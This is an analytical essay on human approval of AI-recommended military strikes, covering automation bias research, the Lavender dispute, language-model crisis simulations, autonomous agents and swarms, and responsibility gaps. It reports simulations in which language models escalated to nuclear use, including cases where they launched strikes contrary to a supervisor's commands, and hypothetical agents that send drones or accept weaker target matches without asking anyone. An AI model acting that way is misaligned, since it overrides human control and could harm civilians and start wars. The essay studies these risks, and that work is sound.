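Explaining a machine's recommendation in more detail may not help the person deciding whether to act on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or too demanding to follow. The most effective designs get people to verify something for themselves.

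At least one check should therefore use information from outside the software. Novak's colleagues could look at a camera picture from another aircraft, without the software's labels on it. They also need to know whether the two governments have started talks, which no sensor on the aircraft can detect. The flagship should send an order to hold as soon as talks start, so that Novak doesn't have to spend four minutes asking.

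### Five draft procedures

The Cove offers five procedures for units to try while formal Australian doctrine is still being prepared. They were written to keep strikes lawful and well documented, without escalation in mind, but most could be adapted to address it fairly easily.

In spoken confirmation, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the software's identifier and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike. This ensures that both have the same facts, though a tired crew can recite them without thinking. To reduce the risk of escalation, the operator should also read out whether striking the target is on the list of reserved actions and what else the target does. Saying "also feeds missile warning" takes about two seconds and might have stopped the strike in the original radar case.

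Staff flag a recommendation if the origin of its training data is unknown, if a partner provided the data, or if the software has recently changed. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and the threshold for a later review. That is too weak for a reserved action, because the other government may respond long before the review begins. A flag on a reserved target should block the strike until a named person clears it. Staff should also flag targets whose other functions nobody has reviewed, because accurate data about a radar can still omit its most important function.

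A second officer must agree to the strike if it exceeds a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm, or if a partner supplied the recommendation. A strike on an isolated radar might not meet the civilian-harm threshold, so units worried about escalation should add thresholds for reserved targets and for the first strike on another state's territory. The Cove also recommends that each unit set a maximum delay for the second officer's answer. That is sensible, but a reserved action should not go ahead if the officer hasn't answered by then.

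**A legal script.** The legal officer works through five questions:

1. Is this a lawful target on evidence independent of the AI?
2. Is the expected civilian harm proportionate?
3. Where did the data come from, and does it carry any flags?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

The first question is the most useful safeguard against relying too heavily on the software. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each, so the legal officer has to prepare most of the answers beforehand. None of the questions is about the other government's reaction, although the last might prompt someone to raise it. Someone who studies that government should judge its likely reaction before the aircraft take off.

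After each strike that an AI system recommended, the unit records the software, the confidence score, the checks and any flags. Higher headquarters combine these records to look for patterns, such as software that often mistakes lighthouses for radars. An unexpected response from the other side should also trigger a review, even if the strike hit its intended target.

### Ninety seconds in practice

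With these changes, the approval in the radar case might go as follows. Commander Osei, who leads the squadron, and Lieutenant Commander Marsh, the legal adviser, are on the same radio channel as Novak.

| Seconds | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Novak reads out the recommendation, score, software version, flags and other functions; Osei acknowledges each |
| 15–25 | Novak checks that Hale's approval covers this site and is still in force, and that no order to hold has arrived |
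| 25–50 | Osei examines an unlabelled picture from a second aircraft |
| 50–80 | Marsh answers the legal questions |
| 80–90 | Novak accepts, rejects or waits |

This schedule leaves no spare time. Marsh could start earlier, while Osei looks at the picture, but the time may still run out if the picture is blurred. An order to hold could also be on its way when Novak accepts, since a message from the flagship takes about two minutes to arrive. He would then have to abort the missile during its four-minute flight.

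If an operator doesn't respond to a recommendation, the system should treat it as refused. An operator-supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it, so forces shouldn't use such weapons in that mode against reserved targets. If Novak refuses a recommendation, anyone who sends it to another operator should have to show that he refused it. If the software finds the radar again ten minutes later, the screen should show the earlier refusal.

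Whoever delays a strike needs to state who will make the outstanding check and by when, for example "Osei will check the second camera and answer by 09:20". Otherwise each person may assume that somebody else is doing it. If the chance to strike passes before the answer arrives, the log should record a decision to wait, not a technical failure.

Novak knows that if he refuses and the radar later guides a missile onto a ship, the log will record that he overruled a recommendation with a score of 0.94. But Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which could make him too reluctant to fire. His commanders can reduce both pressures by judging him on the checks he made and the information he had, rather than on the outcome.

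### Do people really check?

An approval procedure works only if people still examine the evidence after a machine has given them an answer, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, participants judged from the features of ten aircraft whether each was friendly or hostile, with either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing. They could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

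Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to a machine than none at all. People who got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time on AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Switching is not always a sign of bias, because some of the advice was correct.

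Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the modelled rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group.

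This is encouraging because it suggests that military education may help. But the cadets had more background in AI to begin with, and the two surveys were three years apart, so the study can't show that their training made the difference. The results also may not apply to serving officers, who may be more tired, more experienced or more used to a particular system. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend testing mid-career and senior officers next.

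The paper also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates people's distrust of algorithms, since it appears to include participants who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

Rejecting a machine's answer can be as dangerous as accepting it. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Telling Novak simply to distrust his software would therefore be bad advice.

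More accurate software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

The experiments were easier than Novak's task in one important way, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while Novak sees the recommendation first. The unlabelled picture in the approval procedure partly makes up for this, because Osei can say what she thinks the object is before anyone shows her the software's label. The experiments also used a task with a correct answer, so they don't show how well people would resist bad advice about a foreign government's intentions, where nobody may know the right answer even years later.

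### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known argument about real approvals concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied heavily on target lists produced by AI. Officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis.

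The army rejected this account. According to The Cove, it acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post article. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

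The public evidence is inconclusive because the officers are anonymous and the army has an obvious interest in denying the claims. The time spent on an approval also doesn't show by itself whether the approval was meaningful. Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm a target that analysts had studied for a week, but not to judge a name that nobody else had examined.

The two accounts would make different people responsible. If operators had no time to check, responsibility lies largely with whoever set the pace. If commanders chose the acceptable level of confidence, as with the squadron's 90% rule, the decision was largely theirs, and more time for operators might have changed little. The Cove argues that in either case an army using such recommendations on a large scale needs a written procedure for human approval.

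### When the adviser is a language model

The software in the radar case finds and ranks targets. Military staff may also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, what to do about those targets. Researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises, and some of the results were alarming.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

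Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of this game with a small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether users without technical training could reduce the problem. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Instructing the model to list ideas for de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

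Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation came from careless set-up. But they tested only one model, with ten runs for each setting, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model prompted to think about de-escalation might also advise restraint when force is necessary. The person who writes the prompt strongly influences the advice, so the chain of responsibility should explicitly include them.

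In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

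Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about telling a model that a chance to strike will disappear in 90 seconds.

The rules of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost. In real wars, escalating can lead to defeat, and leaders can regret a war even if they win it.

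*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a simpler method. The researchers asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

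The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once can't know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. But consistency doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

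Models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising some countries than others, in 31% of answers for North Korea but only 10% for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, and the study doesn't show how much of it is due to bias. Staff who use a model to predict how the radar's owner will respond should try the same question with other countries' names and check whether any change in the answer is justified.

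A model's choice can depend on the language it reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models play a board game in which a nuclear launch always won and the opponent could not retaliate. Given English instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and in 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. Several other models launched almost every time in any language.

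GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results give a rough idea of how much depends on the test.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis in which escalation gains territory | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game that a launch is certain to win | 93–100% of runs |

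The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question. Still, they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either cautious or aggressive without specifying the task.

Some risks may also grow during a crisis. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with versions of GPT, Gemini and LLaMA. All three models sometimes targeted civilian objects, and the average civilian harm they accepted per strike, on a scale based on estimated casualties, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that gives reasonable advice early in a crisis may therefore need to be checked again later.

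Simulations can reveal that a model's advice is unstable or sensitive to wording before anyone's life depends on it. They can't predict how often a model would cause escalation in real use, because a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and a human would decide whether to follow its advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether the models were more or less cautious than experts would be.

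A force that wants to use a language model should test the exact system it plans to deploy, and retest it after each update. Staff should ask important questions several times, in different words, and set the model's advice aside if the answers conflict. Agreement is only weak support for the advice, because repeated answers from one model are not independent.

### Signs of an empty approval

An approval is empty if the person would have given it whatever the evidence showed. One sign alone proves little. A fast answer, for example, may come from someone who studied the target the night before. Several of these signs together should worry a commander:

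- The approver can't name anything that would have led to a refusal.
- The written reasons are the same for every strike, or repeat the software's own wording.
- Approvals arrive before anyone could have opened the file, which an audit of response times can detect.
- Accepting takes one tap, but refusing requires a written explanation or a call to a superior.
- Nobody ever chooses to wait.
- The second officer looks at the same screen as the first and always agrees.
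- Approvers accept false recommendations that trainers have deliberately slipped in.
- The weapon was already on its way when the approval came, and nobody could have stopped it.
- Nobody involved in approving a reserved target has spoken to anyone who studies the other government.

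## How autonomy breaks the link between an order and its effect

A commander can approve a strike carefully and still have little control over what happens, because machines may make further choices between the approval and the explosion. Suppose that in the radar case Anna Hale, the defence minister, has thought hard about how the other government will react, and Lieutenant Novak, the operator, has checked everything on his screen. The result can still differ in at least six ways from what they decided.

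*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term "temporal displacement" for the time between authorising an attack and a weapon carrying it out. This gap lets a commander deny knowing exactly what the system did, and the denial may well be true.

### The situation changes after approval

Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm could then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

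The commander decided to attack one formation, but the swarm would decide which of the tanks it finds belonged to that formation, and it may have no way to tell. The link between the order and its effect breaks when the swarm treats any nearby tank as a target. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the swarm stayed inside its assigned area. If the swarm then violated the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be liable.

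Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. An area that size could easily contain another unit's tanks, a village or a border.

A target can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Suppose Rear Admiral Brandt has approved strikes on mobile launchers that have fired at the ships, and one of the launchers then drives into a base where the other state keeps nuclear missiles. The software would identify the launcher correctly, but nobody approved an attack on that base.

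An approval should therefore state the facts it depends on, and lapse when they stop being true. For the tanks, those facts might be that the formation is still together and within two kilometres of where the aircraft found it. The enemy could then escape by scattering, which is a real drawback. A commander in an open desert in a declared war might reasonably accept the wider search, but should say so before launch, because it is a different attack.

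### An AI agent interprets the order

Older targeting software works towards goals that programmers set in advance. An agent built on a language model can take an order in plain language, break it into tasks, use sensors and databases to carry them out, check the results and try again. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that with some of these agents, human judgement has no real effect on the steps from finding a target to striking it. She is most concerned about agents that combine data from many sensors or help to manage a battle.

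It is unclear how much progress armed forces have made with such agents, but Davidovic gives good reasons to expect them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

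If Brandt tells such an agent to protect the ships, it might break the order into smaller goals, such as finding and stopping whatever is tracking them. If the camera picture is poor, it might send another drone in for a closer look without asking anyone, and that drone's approach to the coast could itself alarm the other government. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent accepts a weaker match because its memory includes an earlier case in which tree shade altered a vehicle's colour. Even the effect of a written rule about when to consult a human may depend on how the language model interprets it.

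Brandt decided only that the ships needed protection, leaving the agent to decide what protection required, which evidence mattered and when to ask for help. The link between the order and its effect therefore broke well before a recommendation reached Novak.

Novak still makes the final decision, but Davidovic thinks that approving a choice based on evidence an agent selected is not enough. Her minimum standard is that human judgement must be part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened. She gives the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the main reason for the wrongful charge is that the officer left out the video.

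This is persuasive if the approver sees only what the agent provides. It is less persuasive for the radar, because Hale relied on a separate study of the site by Major Lind, the intelligence officer. Commanders have also always relied on staff to filter information, but they can ask a staff officer why a report is missing and discipline one who hid it. An agent may give a plausible answer that doesn't describe how it chose what to show.

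Davidovic also considers having humans supervise the agent while it works. She doubts that people could follow so many decisions without another AI tool, which would itself have to do some interpreting. The humans would then be judging whether the agents seemed to perform well rather than whether to strike.

She considers a ban unrealistic and calls a nominal final sign-off "window-dressing". Her recommendations include testing agents together with the people who will use them, and building in some controls that no language model interprets. The second suits escalation particularly well, because a written instruction to avoid provoking the other state needs a great deal of interpretation and a block on the radar's coordinates needs none. Instructions can also fail outright. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues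 (2025) in which language models, all now out of date, launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

### Agents direct other agents

One person cannot fly a hundred drones, so software has to pass some of the instructions down. *GURU* (2026), a paper on using teams of AI agents in engineering and operations, recounts field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The paper proposes that people set the mission and its limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft coordinate among themselves.

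Suppose Commander Osei, who leads the squadron, orders a search for mobile launchers on the islands and forbids the aircraft to cross the mainland coast. A lead agent divides the search among four other agents, each of which directs three aircraft. Osei decided the purpose and the limit, and the lead agent decided how to divide the work and what to tell the others. The link between Osei's order and what the aircraft do breaks wherever a restriction is not passed on. For example, the lead agent might assign a search area that overlaps the coast without mentioning that the aircraft must not cross it. If each handover preserves a restriction 98% of the time, an order that goes through five handovers has about a 10% chance of losing it.

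*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people working with drone swarms in crisis management, warns that dealing with one level at a time leaves the connections between levels unguarded, and that responsibility gets lost there. Each agent under Osei could pass its own tests while the group broke her order. On-board checks like those Blycha and colleagues propose would keep the aircraft off the mainland, but wouldn't stop them from pursuing a misunderstood goal among the islands.

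The number of aircraft also affects the risk. If each of the 12 has an independent 1% chance of attacking something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the aircraft run the same software and use the same maps and target database. A fault in any of these could make all 12 fail together.

| Source of the 1% risk | At least one wrong attack | All 12 attack wrongly |
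|---|---|---|
| Separate errors in each aircraft | 11.4% | Almost impossible |
| Half separate errors, half a shared fault | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| A shared fault only | 1% | 1% |

The average number of wrong attacks per mission is about 0.12 in every row. The shared fault has a much lower chance of causing any error, 1% rather than 11%, but it could be worse in a crisis. Twelve missiles in the same minute look like a planned attack and leave Osei no aircraft to recall, whereas one stray missile may pass for an accident, and Osei might have time to recall the other 11 aircraft.

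Shared software also makes trials less informative than they seem. Flying 12 identical aircraft past the same lighthouse gives roughly one test's worth of information about the software. Using two different recognition programs across the fleet would reduce the risk of a shared fault, but only if the programs learned from different data.

### Contact is lost

Some weapons can already continue a mission after losing contact with their operators. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator where jamming blocks radio control. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, operators chose the final groups of targets at Russian airfields, but each drone could adjust its path, identify and rank targets, and detonate after losing its signal. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2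 drone had operated fully autonomously against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this.

By the time a weapon loses contact, a human has already decided to launch it and set its instructions for operating without contact. The machine then decides whether what it senses fits those instructions. The link between the order and its effect breaks as soon as something happens that the machine could learn about only from a message, such as the start of a ceasefire.

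The retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan expect commanders to spend less effort controlling systems in battle and more programming them beforehand, according to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*. Commanders would set the limits before launch, much as in Devitt's advance control directives, but they would also specify what a system should do in circumstances nobody anticipated. In practice, this instruction has to be a general default, and near a foreign coast the safest default is usually to turn back.

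Even a cautious default takes time to work. Osei's aircraft turn back after ten minutes without a link and are not allowed to begin new attacks meanwhile. At 200 kilometres an hour, they would still fly another 33 kilometres, which might take them well inland. The other government would see armed aircraft crossing its coast and couldn't know that they no longer had permission to fire. It might even have blocked an order to withdraw by jamming the aircraft to protect the radar.

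Drones in a swarm can lose contact with each other as well as with their operator. A core concern in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) is how armed drones behave when they lose touch with the swarm or its leader. If Osei's recall order reaches the lead aircraft but the leader can't pass it to two of the others, her screen may show that the swarm has received the order while those two fly on.

### The software changes after approval

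Suppose Dr Kaur, the capability manager, accepts version 4.1 of the targeting software after several weeks of trials. The supplier then installs version 4.2 overnight. The new version is better at finding camouflaged launchers, but it mistakes some weather radars for air-defence radars. Hale and Osei relied on Kaur's acceptance of version 4.1, but the next morning version 4.2, which none of them has accepted, selects the targets. The update breaks the link between the order and its effect, even though every signature is still on file.

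Kaur's acceptance ends with any update to targeting. That rule covers this case only if someone notices the update. A new map, a corrected target database or a reworded instruction to a language model can change what the system does just as much, and the version number may stay the same.

Machines that learn while in use are harder to manage because no single update marks when their behaviour changes. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gives the example of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One lift makes an executive wait half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible level, but it can't predict any particular wait, and some errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error.

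An agent's memory can have a similar effect even if the underlying model never changes. Davidovic points out that such an agent may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the difference came from useful information in the agent's memory or from a mistake. Clearing the memory before each mission would make the agent more predictable, but would also erase what it had learned the day before about recognising decoys.

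### Two sides' systems react to each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a "flash war" could develop even faster. Unlike trading programs, which operate within structured limits, military systems would face opponents in conditions that nobody controls.

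Suppose Brandt has approved a rule under which the aircraft jam any radar that locks on to them. The other side's commander has approved a rule that treats jamming as the start of an attack and switches on the missile batteries' targeting radars. Brandt's software then assigns an aircraft to each of those radars. Each rule seems defensive to the person who approved it, but within seconds the other side could see 12 armed aircraft turning towards the coast.

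The humans on each side decided how their own systems would respond, and the machines detected when the conditions for a response were met. The link between an order and its effect breaks where the two sides' systems interact, because the sequence of responses depends on both sets of rules and no one has seen both. If each response takes two seconds, 120 responses could occur in the four minutes a message takes to reach the flagship and come back.

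A missile still takes minutes to arrive, so Novak may be able to abort it even if he had no time to prevent the launch. Jamming and cyber attacks take effect with little or no delay, and could disrupt a warning system before anyone fires. No one has the authority to halt two hostile states the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

Each side can limit its own automatic responses. Brandt might allow two, after which the aircraft would withdraw 50 kilometres and wait for a person's orders. If the other side learned of this limit, it could drive the aircraft away whenever it liked by provoking two responses. That risk might be acceptable in a stand-off, though perhaps not during a battle.

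### Is there a responsibility gap?

These mechanisms all distance people further from the result. Some writers go further and argue that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that in some cases no one can justly be held responsible. Matthias made the general argument in 2004, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar one to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anybody else is to blame.

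That seems fair to the technician, but whoever chose to drive through a sandstorm might have to explain that choice. People can control whether to take a risk without controlling how it turns out. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

Matthias's next premise is that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. He dismisses statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. But armed forces already hold people responsible for decisions based on statistics. An artillery commander who knows roughly how many shells land off target has to decide whether that is acceptable near a school. The premise is much stronger if nobody knows the error rate, for example because the software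 is new or has never been used against the enemy's systems.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that someone must be justly responsible for deaths caused in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. He argues that if no one can answer for their deaths, we treat our enemies like vermin. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, so his objection is to weapons that typically have this result.

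The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has replied that such gaps matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that nobody should accept the existing gaps as inevitable. It also questions whether a clean comparison is possible, since armed forces mostly combine people and machines in teams. Both points are reasonable. Heller's test can show that a new weapon makes matters no worse, but that may not reassure victims of the old weapons.

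Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have disclosed the weapon's flaws, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that sometimes misses, as with artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks punishing the commander for its choices is unfair. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

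The step about commanders is the weakest for existing weapons. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) stresses that Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that can choose their own ends but can't feel pain or pleasure. The 12 aircraft choose among targets but don't choose their own ends, so the argument doesn't excuse their commander.

Sparrow also makes a more modest claim that does apply to the radar case. He considers a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons showing what each object is and how much of a threat it poses. The pilot, who is in much the same position as Novak, has the last word but depends on the icons. If they are wrong, someone has to ask who was responsible for them.

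The accountability gap isn't inevitable, but a force can create one by putting nobody in charge of the choices that matter. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". Governments often take something like the deflationist view. A British submission to the UN, quoted in *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, says there is no gap in how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That may be true, but a law can apply fully to an incident without making any individual guilty.

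### Deploying, accepting and designing

Many people in the military would answer Sparrow by holding commanders responsible for the decision to deploy. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command provides a way to determine responsibility for autonomous weapons. On this approach, we can ask what each person contributed instead of searching for one culprit. Osei chose when to launch, how many aircraft to send and where. It's fair to hold her responsible for those choices, even if she couldn't predict which object the software would attack. It would be unfair if her superiors had ordered the launch over her objections, or if Kaur had hidden a fault from her.

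Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high rank, such as a president or general, agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapons do, even if that person didn't cause it. They call this a "blank check" and would make it a condition of the office. The agreement has to be informed and voluntary, and the weapons should not be deployed unless someone agrees. They compare the arrangement to a captain who accepts blame for the actions of the ship's officers, but they don't endorse such weapons.

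Holding a person responsible is fairer if they agreed to it in advance than if they are picked as a scapegoat afterwards. But informed consent is hard to give when, by assumption, nobody can predict what the machine will do. A person may also accept the risk too lightly because the office is attractive and the disaster seems unlikely. Champagne and Tonkens reply that repeated disasters would make later leaders less willing to sign, but that helps little if the first disaster is a war between nuclear powers.

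Responsibility can also move to the people who design and approve the system. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this argument in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They could attack a harmless van or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks commanders, lawyers and political leaders should settle this trade-off beforehand and build their decision into the system, because an operator under fire would settle it less consistently.

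He anticipates the objection that battles are too varied for this. He asks why a tired person with seconds to decide would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. That is a good question, but a third option is to wait until someone knows more, which is often possible in a stand-off, even if it isn't in a firefight.

Santoro would keep people involved in operations. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it attacked, rather than second-guess its individual choices. Like West, he wants accountability to vary with fault, so an engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would face different consequences from one who ignored a known failure.

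Assigning responsibility to an earlier stage suits mistakes in the software, but that stage can be too remote from the action. An engineer who set a threshold three years ago knew nothing about today's crisis. Davidovic makes the related point that the judgement people exercise when they develop and test a system doesn't serve its purpose if neither the developer's intention nor the commander's helps to explain a particular strike.

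### The moral crumple zone

These replies all concern who ought to be responsible, but in practice blame often falls on the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) introduced its title term for cases in which people wrongly blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

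Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room's instruments indicated too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. About two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored persistent trouble with clogged equipment, and that workers had been cutting corners on valve tests under instructions that saved the company money.

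In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the aircraft still crashes, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

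The same thing could happen to Novak. If the trials establish that the software gives its operator 90 seconds to decide, a disastrous strike will look like the result of his failure to use that time. The log will record his tap much more clearly than the decision, made months earlier, to put one person in charge of 12 aircraft.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technician also had no way to see the malfunction. A strike that starts a crisis would be different, because governments and journalists would demand an explanation on the first day, and Novak would have been looking at a screen that showed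 at least some of the facts.

Elish's cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the operators in them made real mistakes. Elish herself says the Air France pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. So an investigator shouldn't assume the nearest person is innocent either.

Her argument raises a problem for Santoro's proposal. The operator who watches for a general breakdown would do very little most of the time, then have to take over in an emergency. People do this badly, and pilots tend to lose awareness and skill as automation increases. The operator could easily become the moral crumple zone for a badly designed system.

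### When the harm is escalation

Sparrow's argument is about deaths for which someone should be held responsible. But an escalatory strike may kill nobody at first and break no targeting rule, and its harm depends partly on how another government chooses to respond. Some replies to Sparrow are more convincing than others in such cases.

The strongest reply is to hold commanders responsible for deployment. Sending armed aircraft towards a foreign coast in a crisis is risky whatever the software does later, and a commander or minister can know that at the time. This applies even when two sides' systems react to each other. Brandt can't know the other side's rules, but he can be held responsible for letting his own aircraft respond automatically without a limit. The reply fails if he had no access to the relevant intelligence, such as the radar's link to missile warning in the original case.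 Responsibility then lies mainly with whoever should have told him.

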